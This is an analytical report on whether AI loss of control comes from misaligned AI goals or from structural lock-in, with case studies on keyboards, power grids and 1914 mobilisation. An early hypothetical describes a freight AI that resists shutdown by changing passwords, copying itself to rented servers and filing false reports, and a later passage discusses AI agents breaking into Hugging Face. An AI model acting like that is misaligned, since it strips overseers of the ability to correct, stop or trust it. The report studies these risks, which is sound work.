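# Can AI Escape Human Control Without Misaligned Goals? Structural Momentum Compared with AI Intentions

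## Two explanations for losing control of AI, and how to tell them apart

Loss of control of AI means that people can no longer steer or stop the AI systems they rely on, or can no longer steer the course of events that those systems have come to run. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry in the early decades of computing. There are now two competing explanations of how it could happen. On the agent-centred account, people lose control because AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals. On the structural account, people lose control through competition, dependence and feedback between institutions, whatever the goals of any single AI system.

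A hypothetical freight company shows the difference. Its directors hand pricing, purchasing and routing to an AI system, and profits rise. Three years later they notice that the company has stopped serving most small towns. None of them wanted that, and they vote to give the decisions back to their staff.

Suppose that the system resists when engineers try to withdraw its permissions. They find that it has changed the passwords, copied itself to rented servers and filed false reports about which routes lose money. It resists because it acquired an aim during training that its developer never intended, and people who can switch it off are an obstacle to that aim.

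Suppose instead that the system follows every instruction and the directors can switch it off at any time. But every rival has bought a similar system. The finance department calculates that if people set prices again, the company would lose its customers within a season. The planners who knew the routes have also left. So the directors leave the system on. The directors of the rival firms make the same calculation and leave theirs on too, though neither group much likes what has happened to the small towns.

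In both cases, the board wants to regain control of its decisions and can't. The outcome alone doesn't show which story led to it, but the remedies are almost entirely different. Better training would have prevented the loss of control at the company whose system rebelled, but it would not help the company whose system followed instructions, because that software has no fault to correct.

### The case for each account

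The agent-centred account starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A wrong goal is harmless in a game but dangerous in a system that plans well and has access to money and computers, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if nobody can interrupt the system (the power-seeking argument). People normally fix a faulty machine by noticing the fault and correcting it, but such a system's behaviour would work against both steps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss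 of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on power-seeking systems because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

The structural account requires fewer assumptions, because it makes no claim about what training puts inside a model, and it would still apply if alignment research succeeded completely. Each decision to delegate makes sense to the person who makes it, given what everyone else is doing, but together these decisions remove the option of going back. This can happen without anyone being malicious or mistaken about their own interests. Historians have described older technologies becoming hard to reverse in a similar way, which they call technological momentum, and the argument about gradual disempowerment extends the idea to the economy, culture and the state. The account's weakness is that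 people do sometimes regulate, strike, sign treaties or accept lower profits, so its defenders have to explain why people would not do so this time.

The two accounts also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions for a severe loss of control: capable systems, a propensity in those systems to use their capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. People create that environment, often in a hurry.

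In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in drew both kinds of explanation within about two weeks. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treated it as a warning about agents that adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the panel also named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Even if OpenAI's carelessness was to blame, the structural explanation applies only if there is some reason a careful company in its position would have drifted into the same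 carelessness.

### What people lose when they lose control

Official definitions of losing control mostly concern control over the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes of situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Under either definition, the freight company with the obedient system has not lost control, because its directors can still direct the system, modify it and shut it down. Anyone who adopts such a definition has therefore settled the dispute in favour of the agent-centred account before looking at any evidence.

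*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people instead, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. An outcome that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, doesn't count as a goal. Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the parts of the organisation must work toward compatible goals, both across levels of the hierarchy and between departments on the same level.

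The list helps identify what failed in each version of the freight company. The rebellious system broke the loop by sending false reports, which spoiled the sensing, and changing passwords, which blocked the intervention. With the obedient system, the loop is intact. The directors see the problem, know what they want and can reach the switch, but they lack capacity because the company could not absorb the loss of business from switching the system off.

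Chin and colleagues add that one has to ask who is in control and at what level. A lorry driver controls the lorry, while the company controls the network. The freight directors might keep control of their company while the small towns lose any say over whether goods reach them. On a larger scale, a few people could keep control while everyone else loses it. This is power concentration, which is different from all humans losing control. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system is deciding the cases.

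That last example also shows the drawback of such a broad definition. If an overwhelmed court counts, so does almost any struggling institution, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. The opposite objection is that nobody ever controlled an economy or a political system, so there is no control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this from the theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping incentives and conditions so that a system reliably moves towards what one wants is already control, though imperfect. This seems right, since a government that can bring down inflation within two years has some control that it could lose.

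The broad definition is more useful when combined with a threshold from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The same report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, from passive loss of control. In passive scenarios, no system resists, but people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. They may trust its judgement too much, its decisions may come too fast to check, or anyone who stops to check them may lose out to competitors. The report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind, as does *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. This focus is part of the reason a reader will find far more evidence on active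 loss of control than on passive.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control matches the one between agent-centred and structural explanations only roughly. A person could instruct an AI system to undermine everyone else's control, which would be active loss without any misaligned goal. Passive loss could also happen without competition, if people handed over decisions out of laziness. The two kinds of loss can also reinforce each other. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their own staff may struggle to verify the oversight. This is a step towards passive loss, and it would make active loss easier to miss.

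### From "technique" to structural risk

The idea that nobody controls technology is much older than the current worry about AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul built *The Technological Society* (1954) around it, and Heystee (2023) sets out his argument in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field, that people arrive at by calculation and adopt because nothing more efficient is available. He argued that technique augments itself, because each solution creates problems that only further technique can solve. Productive machinery, for example, requires new commercial methods to put it to full use. Making and consuming all those goods brings people into cities, and cities need planning and mass amusement to be bearable. Nobody makes much of a choice at any point, because the efficient method wins wars and sells more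 goods. Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous. Heystee applies this to AI, arguing that people who fear machines might one day get out of control have overlooked that technology is already out of control.

Read literally, this is close to mysticism, though Heystee notes that Ellul did not think technique exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out. Some of the causal claims still go too far. On Heystee's reading, Ellul would trace AI to technical problems, such as the need to process ever more data, rather than to financial incentives. That is hard to believe when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the entire output of one of the world's thirty largest economies. Ellul's example of atomic energy has a similar weakness. He held that research had to produce the bomb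 before it could produce industrial power. But a reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and the bomb came next because a government at war decided it should.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner addressed this gap in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner agreed that technology often seems to run itself and that organisations bend their aims to suit the tools they have. But he attributed this apparent autonomy to political arrangements. A large technical system works rather like a law because it settles who decides and who depends on whom, but people mostly accept it without the debate a law would get. On this view, the freight directors are constrained by credit terms, ownership rules and competition law, all of which people made and could remake. Winner's version is more useful here because it leads to answerable questions about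 who could change the arrangements and what they would lose by doing so.

AI policy analysts used to sort risks into accidents, where a system fails, and misuse, where someone uses one to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation everyone acts in. For instance, AI might blur the line between attack and defence, make a contest look winner-take-all, or force developers to trade safety against performance. In nuclear deterrence, any of these could raise the chance of war even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused anything.

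In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) asks people to stop dividing AI existential risk into accidents and misuse. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests nobody could foresee the danger, when it is painfully obvious and developers are not taking it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests someone who intends harm, but in Krueger's view almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as climate change is, but the short post gives no estimate to support this.

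In a reply to the post, the safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas the word "structural" seems to excuse everyone. Krueger granted that this was a good point. Krueger also warns that structural risk does not mean risk without out-of-control AI, and refers readers to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. A race between companies, for example, might lead one of them to release a system that resists shutdown. Sorting disasters into categories therefore will not separate the two explanations, because one disaster can belong to several categories.

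### Aligned with whom?

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, put a harder case to Krueger, in which two countries are at war. The generals on each side want their AI to help them win, and it does, even when that means killing enemies and bystanders. Together, the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes counted this as neither an accident nor misuse, since each AI did what its makers asked. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications.

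They agree on every event in the story but disagree about what it takes for an AI system to do what people want, and much of the larger dispute depends on the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The same system can be aligned by one of these standards and misaligned by another. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, which made it misaligned with the airline but hardly with the passenger. Similarly, the freight system follows the board's instructions but is badly aligned with what the small towns want.

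The claim that people could lose control even if every AI system were aligned depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that each system tries to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, the claim is a serious one, and the war story is one way it could be true. If it means aligned with humanity, the claim comes close to contradicting itself, because a system that helped to bring about an outcome humanity rejects would not count as aligned. Two people who use different definitions can therefore disagree about the claim even when they expect the same future.

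The narrower meaning, which researchers call intent alignment, is better for comparing the accounts. Under it, misaligned goals are aims or dispositions that a system's developer or user did not intend and would reject. Some defenders of the agent-centred account will find this too narrow. They can say that a system that really served its principal would warn the freight directors where the race was heading and help them reach an agreement with their rivals. The directors already know where the race is heading, so a warning would achieve little. An agreement might achieve a good deal, but whether AI could help competitors reach and keep one is a question of fact that a definition can't settle.

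### Three tests

Telling the two explanations apart in a real case requires asking what would have happened under different conditions. The following sections apply the three most useful questions to every case.

The replacement test is to consider whether the outcome would still occur if the agents involved were replaced by others with different goals. If the rebellious freight system were replaced by one that accepts shutdown, the directors would get their decisions back, so the system's goals mattered. If the obedient system were replaced by any other competent one, or the directors by those of a rival firm, nothing would change. The test is limited because its result depends on how different the replacements are. A board that would rather go bankrupt than abandon a small town would break the pattern, but people that selfless would change the outcome in almost any case. The fair comparison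 is therefore with replacements that could realistically be found in the job.

The pressure test keeps the same agents but removes the competition, or the tight coupling that leaves no time between one party's move and the next party's reaction. Without rivals, the directors with the obedient system switch it off and hire planners, while the directors with the rebellious system are no better off. The test can miss the effects of earlier pressure. If a developer cut testing short to beat a competitor to market, the resulting flaw remains after the competitor has gone, so removing the pressure only at the end won't show that it contributed to the loss of control.

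The reversal test is whether people who saw the outcome and disliked it could undo it, and how difficult that would be. It measures lock-in, a state that has become very difficult or impossible to leave, even for people who would prefer another. Both freight companies do badly on it, for opposite reasons, so we can use it to judge how much a case matters, but we need the other tests to choose between the two explanations.

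The replacement and pressure tests can also each identify a cause in the same case. Suppose a disaster required both a misaligned system and a race that put the system in charge too early. Removing either would have prevented the disaster, so it is fair to attribute the whole disaster to either one. Estimates of how much risk each account explains therefore need not add up to a hundred per cent.

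No society has yet lost control to AI in the severe sense, so the tests have to use cases that each contain part of the problem. Keyboards, power grids and the mobilisation plans of 1914 involve no AI, so misaligned AI cannot have caused what happened, and they show what institutions can do without it. The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 adds automatic traders acting at machine speed. With pricing algorithms and language models trained to compete, researchers can change one factor and rerun the experiment. The production web and the gradual disempowerment argument describe the whole path to a loss of control, but they are arguments rather than observations. Oil states and chatbot conversations can be used to check some of their premises. The attack on Hugging Face and the race between AI companies both involve capable systems and strong competition.

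The cases in this report were chosen because they bear on one explanation or the other, not sampled at random, so we can't estimate how likely either kind of failure is by counting the cases that favour each side.

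## Keyboards and power grids: how a technology becomes hard to reverse

The idea of technological momentum comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his book *Networks of Power*, which covers the years from 1880 to 1930. Early in that period, people still had choices. Thomas Edison worked with direct current, and the industry later switched to alternating current. Hughes thought that newspapers, engineering schools and investors influenced this outcome as well as engineering, and that direct current might have served with enough research. Cities also built very different systems from the same technology. Chicago and Berlin had a few large power stations near the centre, while London had many small ones. Hughes attributed the difference partly to how each city divided authority among local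 governments. He also argued that London's scattered supply held back its industry, but that is harder to establish because the cities differed in so many other ways.

As the systems grew, the choices narrowed because engineers had learned one way of solving problems, factories had tooled up to make particular parts, and banks had money tied up in the equipment already installed. Government agencies, professional societies and universities had also organised themselves around the system. Hughes called the resulting resistance to change momentum. He argued that society shapes a technology early on, but that the technology starts to influence society as it matures. Some of the growth had a purely technical cause. According to *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, a power company runs more efficiently when it serves a wide area whose customers need electricity at different times of day,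 so grids tend to spread.

Momentum also makes it harder to sell something new. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how Elmer Sperry, an inventor of the gyrocompass, rarely found a manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. He often had to set up an organisation to make and sell his inventions, but he did get his compass built. For Hughes, momentum only raises the effort that a change requires, which is a much milder claim than Ellul's. Most historians seem to agree with Hughes. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that technologies are social products that democracies can control.

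### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Hughes described momentum but offered no way to calculate when it sets in. In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur presented a model that does this for a simple case. The version he published in 1989 has over 13,000 citations, according to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* by the social scientist Scott Page.

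Suppose people are replacing worn-out machines with one of two new technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of the people (type R) value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half (type S) value A at 8 and B at 10. Each person who adopts a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who chooses later, perhaps because makers improve a product as they gain experience with it. People choose one at a time, in random order. Each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

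At first every R takes A and every S takes B, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one as if by coin toss. If 11 people have chosen A and 7 have chosen B, then A is worth 8 plus 5.5 to the next S, and B is worth 10 plus 3.5. Both come to 13.5, so the S has no reason to prefer either. But if one more R arrives first, A's lead grows to five, and A is worth 14 to an S while B is still worth 13.5. The next S then takes A, which makes A more attractive still, and everyone who follows chooses A too.

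The tipping point is the gap between an S's two starting values, divided by what each earlier adopter adds: (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4. Once A leads by more than 4, it has won for good. The same calculation for type R gives the point at which B wins. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers, because a random walk that reaches one never leaves it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note on the model, treats the process as a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one is broke. If people who value both technologies equally stick to their original favourite, one technology wins after 25 adopters on average. Each starts with an even chance of winning, but A's chance rises to 80 per cent once it leads by three.

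The result depends on returns that rise with use, but some technologies have returns that fall. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. When returns fall, the leading technology becomes less attractive and people turn to the other one. In Arthur's symmetrical model, the market then ends up evenly divided, whatever order the adopters arrive in.

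In the model, a government that prefers B needs a much smaller subsidy if it acts early. At the start, slightly more than 2 per adopter would persuade even type R to take B, and the government could stop paying after five adopters. If it waits until A leads by 20, it needs to offer more than 8 to persuade an S and more than 12 to persuade an R. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to intervene early, but he admitted that nobody may know at that stage which technology deserves the help.

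Arthur simplified the model by leaving out several things people do in real markets. Adopters can't wait to see which technology wins, and they don't consider what later adopters will do. Nobody owns A or B, so no company can cut its price to build an early lead. The value of extra users also has to keep growing. If it levels off early enough, the two technologies can share the market.

### The dispute over QWERTY

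Economists call a process path dependent when its result depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Their favourite example is the standard keyboard, and they have argued about it for decades.

David (1985) started the argument with a history of the typewriter keyboard, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from clashing, and the Remington company began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with this layout, and competitors soon offered others. Late in that decade, people developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and trainees wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers, who could change a keyboard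 cheaply, adopted the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as new designs were eliminating the clashes it was meant to prevent.

David also thought the industry had settled on the "wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments with the keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Faster typing in those experiments supposedly repaid the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days.

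Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They restated their case in Reason magazine in *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes serious flaws in the Navy experiment. Fourteen typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak keyboards, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained only 28 per cent. But the experimenters calculated the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last tests, and the QWERTY group's from the averages of its first four and last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web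 page about the layout, concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best.

Strong ran his own trial for the US government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who had stayed with QWERTY and received extra training. This result contradicts the ten-day figure. It is weaker evidence about which layout is better, because the groups were small and every typist had started on QWERTY. The trial most directly measured how much retraining a switch requires, and the need for extensive retraining is part of David's explanation.

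In the survey *Path Dependence*, Puffert, an economist who had worked as David's research assistant, agrees partly with each side. Puffert accepts that the claims for Dvorak's dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and that retraining typists would probably cost more than it gained. Studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put QWERTY's disadvantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. But Puffert finds that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that typists using rival keyboards had won speed contests, but David's explanation rested on the typing lessons that schools offered for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis had no evidence that rival manufacturers provided enough lessons of their own.

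Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, challenged a different claim, that the world got this layout by accident. On an early Remington typewriter, adjacent typebars tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Kay searched *A Tale of Two Cities* for consecutive letters whose typebars would have been neighbours. Such a pair came up about once in 860 words with QWERTY, but would have come up once in 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard and once in 27 with Dvorak's. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit. This is convincing for the 1870s, but it doesn't explain why people still use the layout on machines without typebars. Arthur thought most real cases were like this, in that people choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, too much else depends on it.

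### Harmful and arbitrary lock-in

People can be unable to leave a standard even when it is a good one, though much of the dispute over QWERTY is about whether it is bad. Arthur gave the example of an island where cars arrive for the first time and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to the left, everyone does, and no driver can sensibly switch alone, even though the right would have worked just as well. Similarly, in the example with types R and S, either outcome disappoints one type, the S types if A wins and the R types if B wins.

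Puffert illustrates harmful lock-in with another version of Arthur's model, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same number of people had adopted it instead. Each person still chose the technology that was worth more to them at the time.

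Liebowitz and Margolis object that an owner of B would see the opportunity, sell B below cost at first and make the money back later. They reserve their most serious category of path dependence for cases where people could escape a bad outcome at a cost smaller than the benefit, and they doubt that such cases exist. David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that such cases are ruled out almost by definition, since rational people would not stay in a situation they could profitably leave. As he and Arthur used the term, lock-in means only that a system has entered a state it will not leave without some outside force. The state may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets. Even if leaving is no longer worth the cost, people might have avoided that cost by choosing differently at the start.

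David's definition is more useful for questions about control. The directors of the freight company with the obedient system calculated that taking decisions back from the system would cost more than it was worth. If they were right, their situation would not count as a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's criterion, even though they have lost something they wanted to keep.

### Ways out

Britain's coal wagons are an example of a reversal. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. The American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as early as 1915. Puffert reports a dispute about whether they were inefficient, since one historian has argued that small deliveries suited the customers. The historian Scott later found that few customers benefited, and estimated that modern wagons under railway ownership would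 have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law required railways to carry them at set rates or compensate their owners. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons were replaced. Much of what looked like a technical constraint was a set of property rights, which Winner would have recognised.

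Private companies can sometimes coordinate without a government taking them over. By the 1870s, North American railways had six track gauges in wide use. As long-distance traffic grew, companies merged into larger systems or cooperated with their neighbours, and the continent soon had a standard gauge. The companies did not look for the best gauge, however. Wherever countries have resolved such differences, they have settled on one of the earliest gauges.

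A new technology can also upset an old arrangement from outside. David's example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the rules that governed the American telephone industry and eventually contributed to the break-up of AT&T. Gateway technologies are less disruptive because they let people combine two systems without abandoning either. From the 1890s, rotary converters allowed power companies to supply direct-current equipment from alternating-current networks. The Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. This solved the problem of incompatible machines, but typists still had to learn the new layout, and few computer users have ever changed over.

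### Applying the tests

If different office managers and typists had been choosing in the 1890s, one keyboard would probably still have become standard, though perhaps a different one. In Arthur's model, even a large change in what people want only delays the result. If each type of adopter valued its second choice at 4 instead of 8, a technology would need a lead of 13 adopters to win, which would take 169 adopters on average instead of 25. The replacement test therefore favours a structural explanation. Replacements who could foresee the outcome and act together might avoid it, but office managers who each bought a few typewriters could not do that.

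The pressure test has to be adapted, because the pressure on a typist comes from the need to match what others use. Without that need, type R would keep choosing A and type S would keep choosing B, so both technologies would survive. Removing the pressure after one technology has won makes less difference. A computer user can switch to Dvorak without asking anyone, but few do, which suggests either that habit is enough to keep people on QWERTY or that QWERTY was never much worse.

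The results of the reversal test vary widely. Strong's typists needed about a hundred hours of practice to change keyboards. Spain has kept its own track gauge because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Changing the coal wagons required a change of ownership across two industries. These obstacles are real, but none makes reversal impossible, so none of these cases is a loss of control in the severe sense.

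The cases show that lock-in can happen without a machine that has goals. How far they apply to AI depends on whether each adopter chooses freely and nobody coordinates, as Arthur assumed. The leading AI developers are few, they own what they sell, and they can talk to one another and to governments, which should make agreement easier than it was for thousands of typists. But they also have far more money at stake, and a country that fears a rival may not feel free to choose.

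The two cases also differ in the role of skill. Typists stay with QWERTY because they already know it, and they could learn another layout while still using QWERTY. The freight company depended on its AI system partly because its route planners had left. To end that dependence, the directors would have to find people who still knew how to plan routes.

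## The mobilisation plans of July 1914

In the summer of 1914 the governments of Europe decided within days whether to go to war, and many people have since believed that the governments' own war plans left them no choice. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, Germany mobilised to support Austria-Hungary, and by 4 August France and Britain were at war too. The British historian Taylor (1969) argued in *War by Timetable* that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. If Taylor was right, several governments together lost control of events without any machine disobeying them.

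### How the plans worked

To mobilise, an army called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train. Ham's *War by train timetable* cites the historian David Stevenson's estimate that France needed 10,000 trains for this. Staff officers wrote the schedules in peacetime, because one train in the wrong place could hold up all those behind it.

Speed mattered most to Germany, which faced France in the west and France's ally Russia in the east. The German plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Russia taking longer to assemble its army. Most German troops would march through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then travel east to meet the Russians. If Russia started early, Germany had less time to beat France. Russia could mobilise and then wait, but Germany could hardly mobilise without attacking, because its plan required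 the army to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days.

Russia therefore gained by starting its preparations quietly. In *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how the Russian government decided on 24 and 25 July to take secret measures that would speed up a later mobilisation. German intelligence noticed them. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

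A partial mobilisation might have been less provocative. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary alone by calling up men in only four military districts. But the army had no proper plan for this. Its officers warned that a partial call-up would use trains and reservists that the full plan needed elsewhere, and would leave the army in confusion if Germany joined in. On 29 July the Tsar approved general mobilisation, then changed the order to a partial one that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II. The next afternoon his advisers persuaded him to order general mobilisation again.

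Wilhelm also tried to change a mobilisation plan on 1 August. He had just ordered mobilisation when his ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying to do so would produce an armed crowd without supplies. Wilhelm nevertheless halted the advance into Luxembourg. Late that evening King George V explained by telegram that there had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm let Moltke go ahead with the advance.

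Moltke was right that the General Staff had no current plan for fighting in the east alone, but it had kept one up to date until 1913 and then dropped it. Hermann von Staabs, who ran the railway section, argued after the war that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies east by mid-August, though he had his section's reputation to defend. Even if Wilhelm had got his way, Germany would still have been at war with Russia, so the episode shows at most that the plan made the war bigger.

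### Evidence that leaders chose war

No government mentioned an unstoppable timetable when it decided to go to war, according to a passage from Holger Herwig's history *The Marne, 1914* that appears on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020). On Herwig's account, civilian leaders weighed their alternatives and chose war, and the deployment plans took over only after that.

Trachtenberg adds that the leaders knew what mobilising could lead to. If the Russians had thought their preparations harmless, they would not have needed to hide them. He accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. At three in the morning on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was demanding that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and the British foreign secretary was offering to help arrange one. But Bethmann had changed course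 only after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation. Russia's preparations had helped prompt the negotiations, so we can't assume that diplomacy would have succeeded if Russia had not mobilised.

The German historian Fritz Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders wanted the war. In Fischer's account, the civilians made the generals wait until Russia had mobilised, so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves. If this is true, it counts against Taylor's argument, because a government controlled by its timetable would not have delayed for the sake of appearances. Fischer also claimed that Germany had decided on war at a meeting in December 1912, but almost all historians have abandoned that claim, and Fischer eventually denied having made it. Trachtenberg objects that Fischer ignored Russia's early preparations, which help to explain why the German generals were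 so impatient.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, revives the case for deliberate choice without relying on the 1912 meeting. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would probably be long and bloody. There is good evidence that Moltke, at least, expected such a war. In 1905 he predicted that a war against France alone would exhaust the German people even if they won. It is harder to show that the government as a whole was pursuing domination. Germany had made few economic preparations for a long war, and Bethmann's change of course on 30 July fits poorly with a plan to provoke one.

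The railways also had a slower influence on the decision than the one Taylor proposed. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) describes a 1913 Franco-Russian agreement to build railways that by 1917 or 1918 would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Russia was also enlarging its army, while Germany would struggle to pay for further increases. German leaders concluded that their chances of winning would only get worse. Stevenson calls the arms race a necessary but not sufficient condition for the war. As late as spring 1914, Berlin was considering new railways and fortresses as ways to keep its advantage without fighting.

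### The security dilemma

Defenders of a structural explanation can accept that leaders made choices and still ask why so many made dangerous ones. Their main answer is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and everyone may end up in more danger. The problem is worst when attackers have the advantage, because a state that waits may lose, and when outsiders can't tell whether a state is preparing to defend itself or to attack. Russia's early measures in July fit this description well.

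Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. Leaders who thought a first strike could win had reason to hurry, keep secrets and seize any favourable moment. On this view, the pressure to act first rested partly on a mistaken belief, but it was no easier to escape, because a general who recognised the mistake still had to deal with neighbours who were planning to attack.

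Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in the rival capitals. On 30 July, a Russian attaché reported "unconcealed joy" among French staff officers at a good strategic opportunity. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies in the same forum that the resemblance is misleading, because France and Russia would have preferred peace and prepared for war only when they thought Germany had made it unavoidable. This disagreement matters more than the exact order of the mobilisations, because if Copeland is right, the security dilemma describes France and Russia quite well but leaves out Germany's reason for wanting war.

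### Dafoe's argument about competition

Another defence of the structural view is based on changes over decades rather than weeks. After Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia and Italy all introduced versions of its conscription system. When France adopted a repeating rifle with smokeless powder in 1886, the other large armies had their own within ten years. The governments argued with their parliaments or generals about the details, but ended up with very similar armies.

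Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risks from AI, has proposed a mechanism for this kind of convergence, called military–economic adaptationism. Some combinations of technologies and the institutions built around them give societies more military or economic power than others. Societies with the stronger combinations conquer or outcompete their rivals, and other societies copy them to avoid the same fate. Over time, these combinations spread even if few people like them. A society can refuse to adopt them, but it may not survive if competition is severe.

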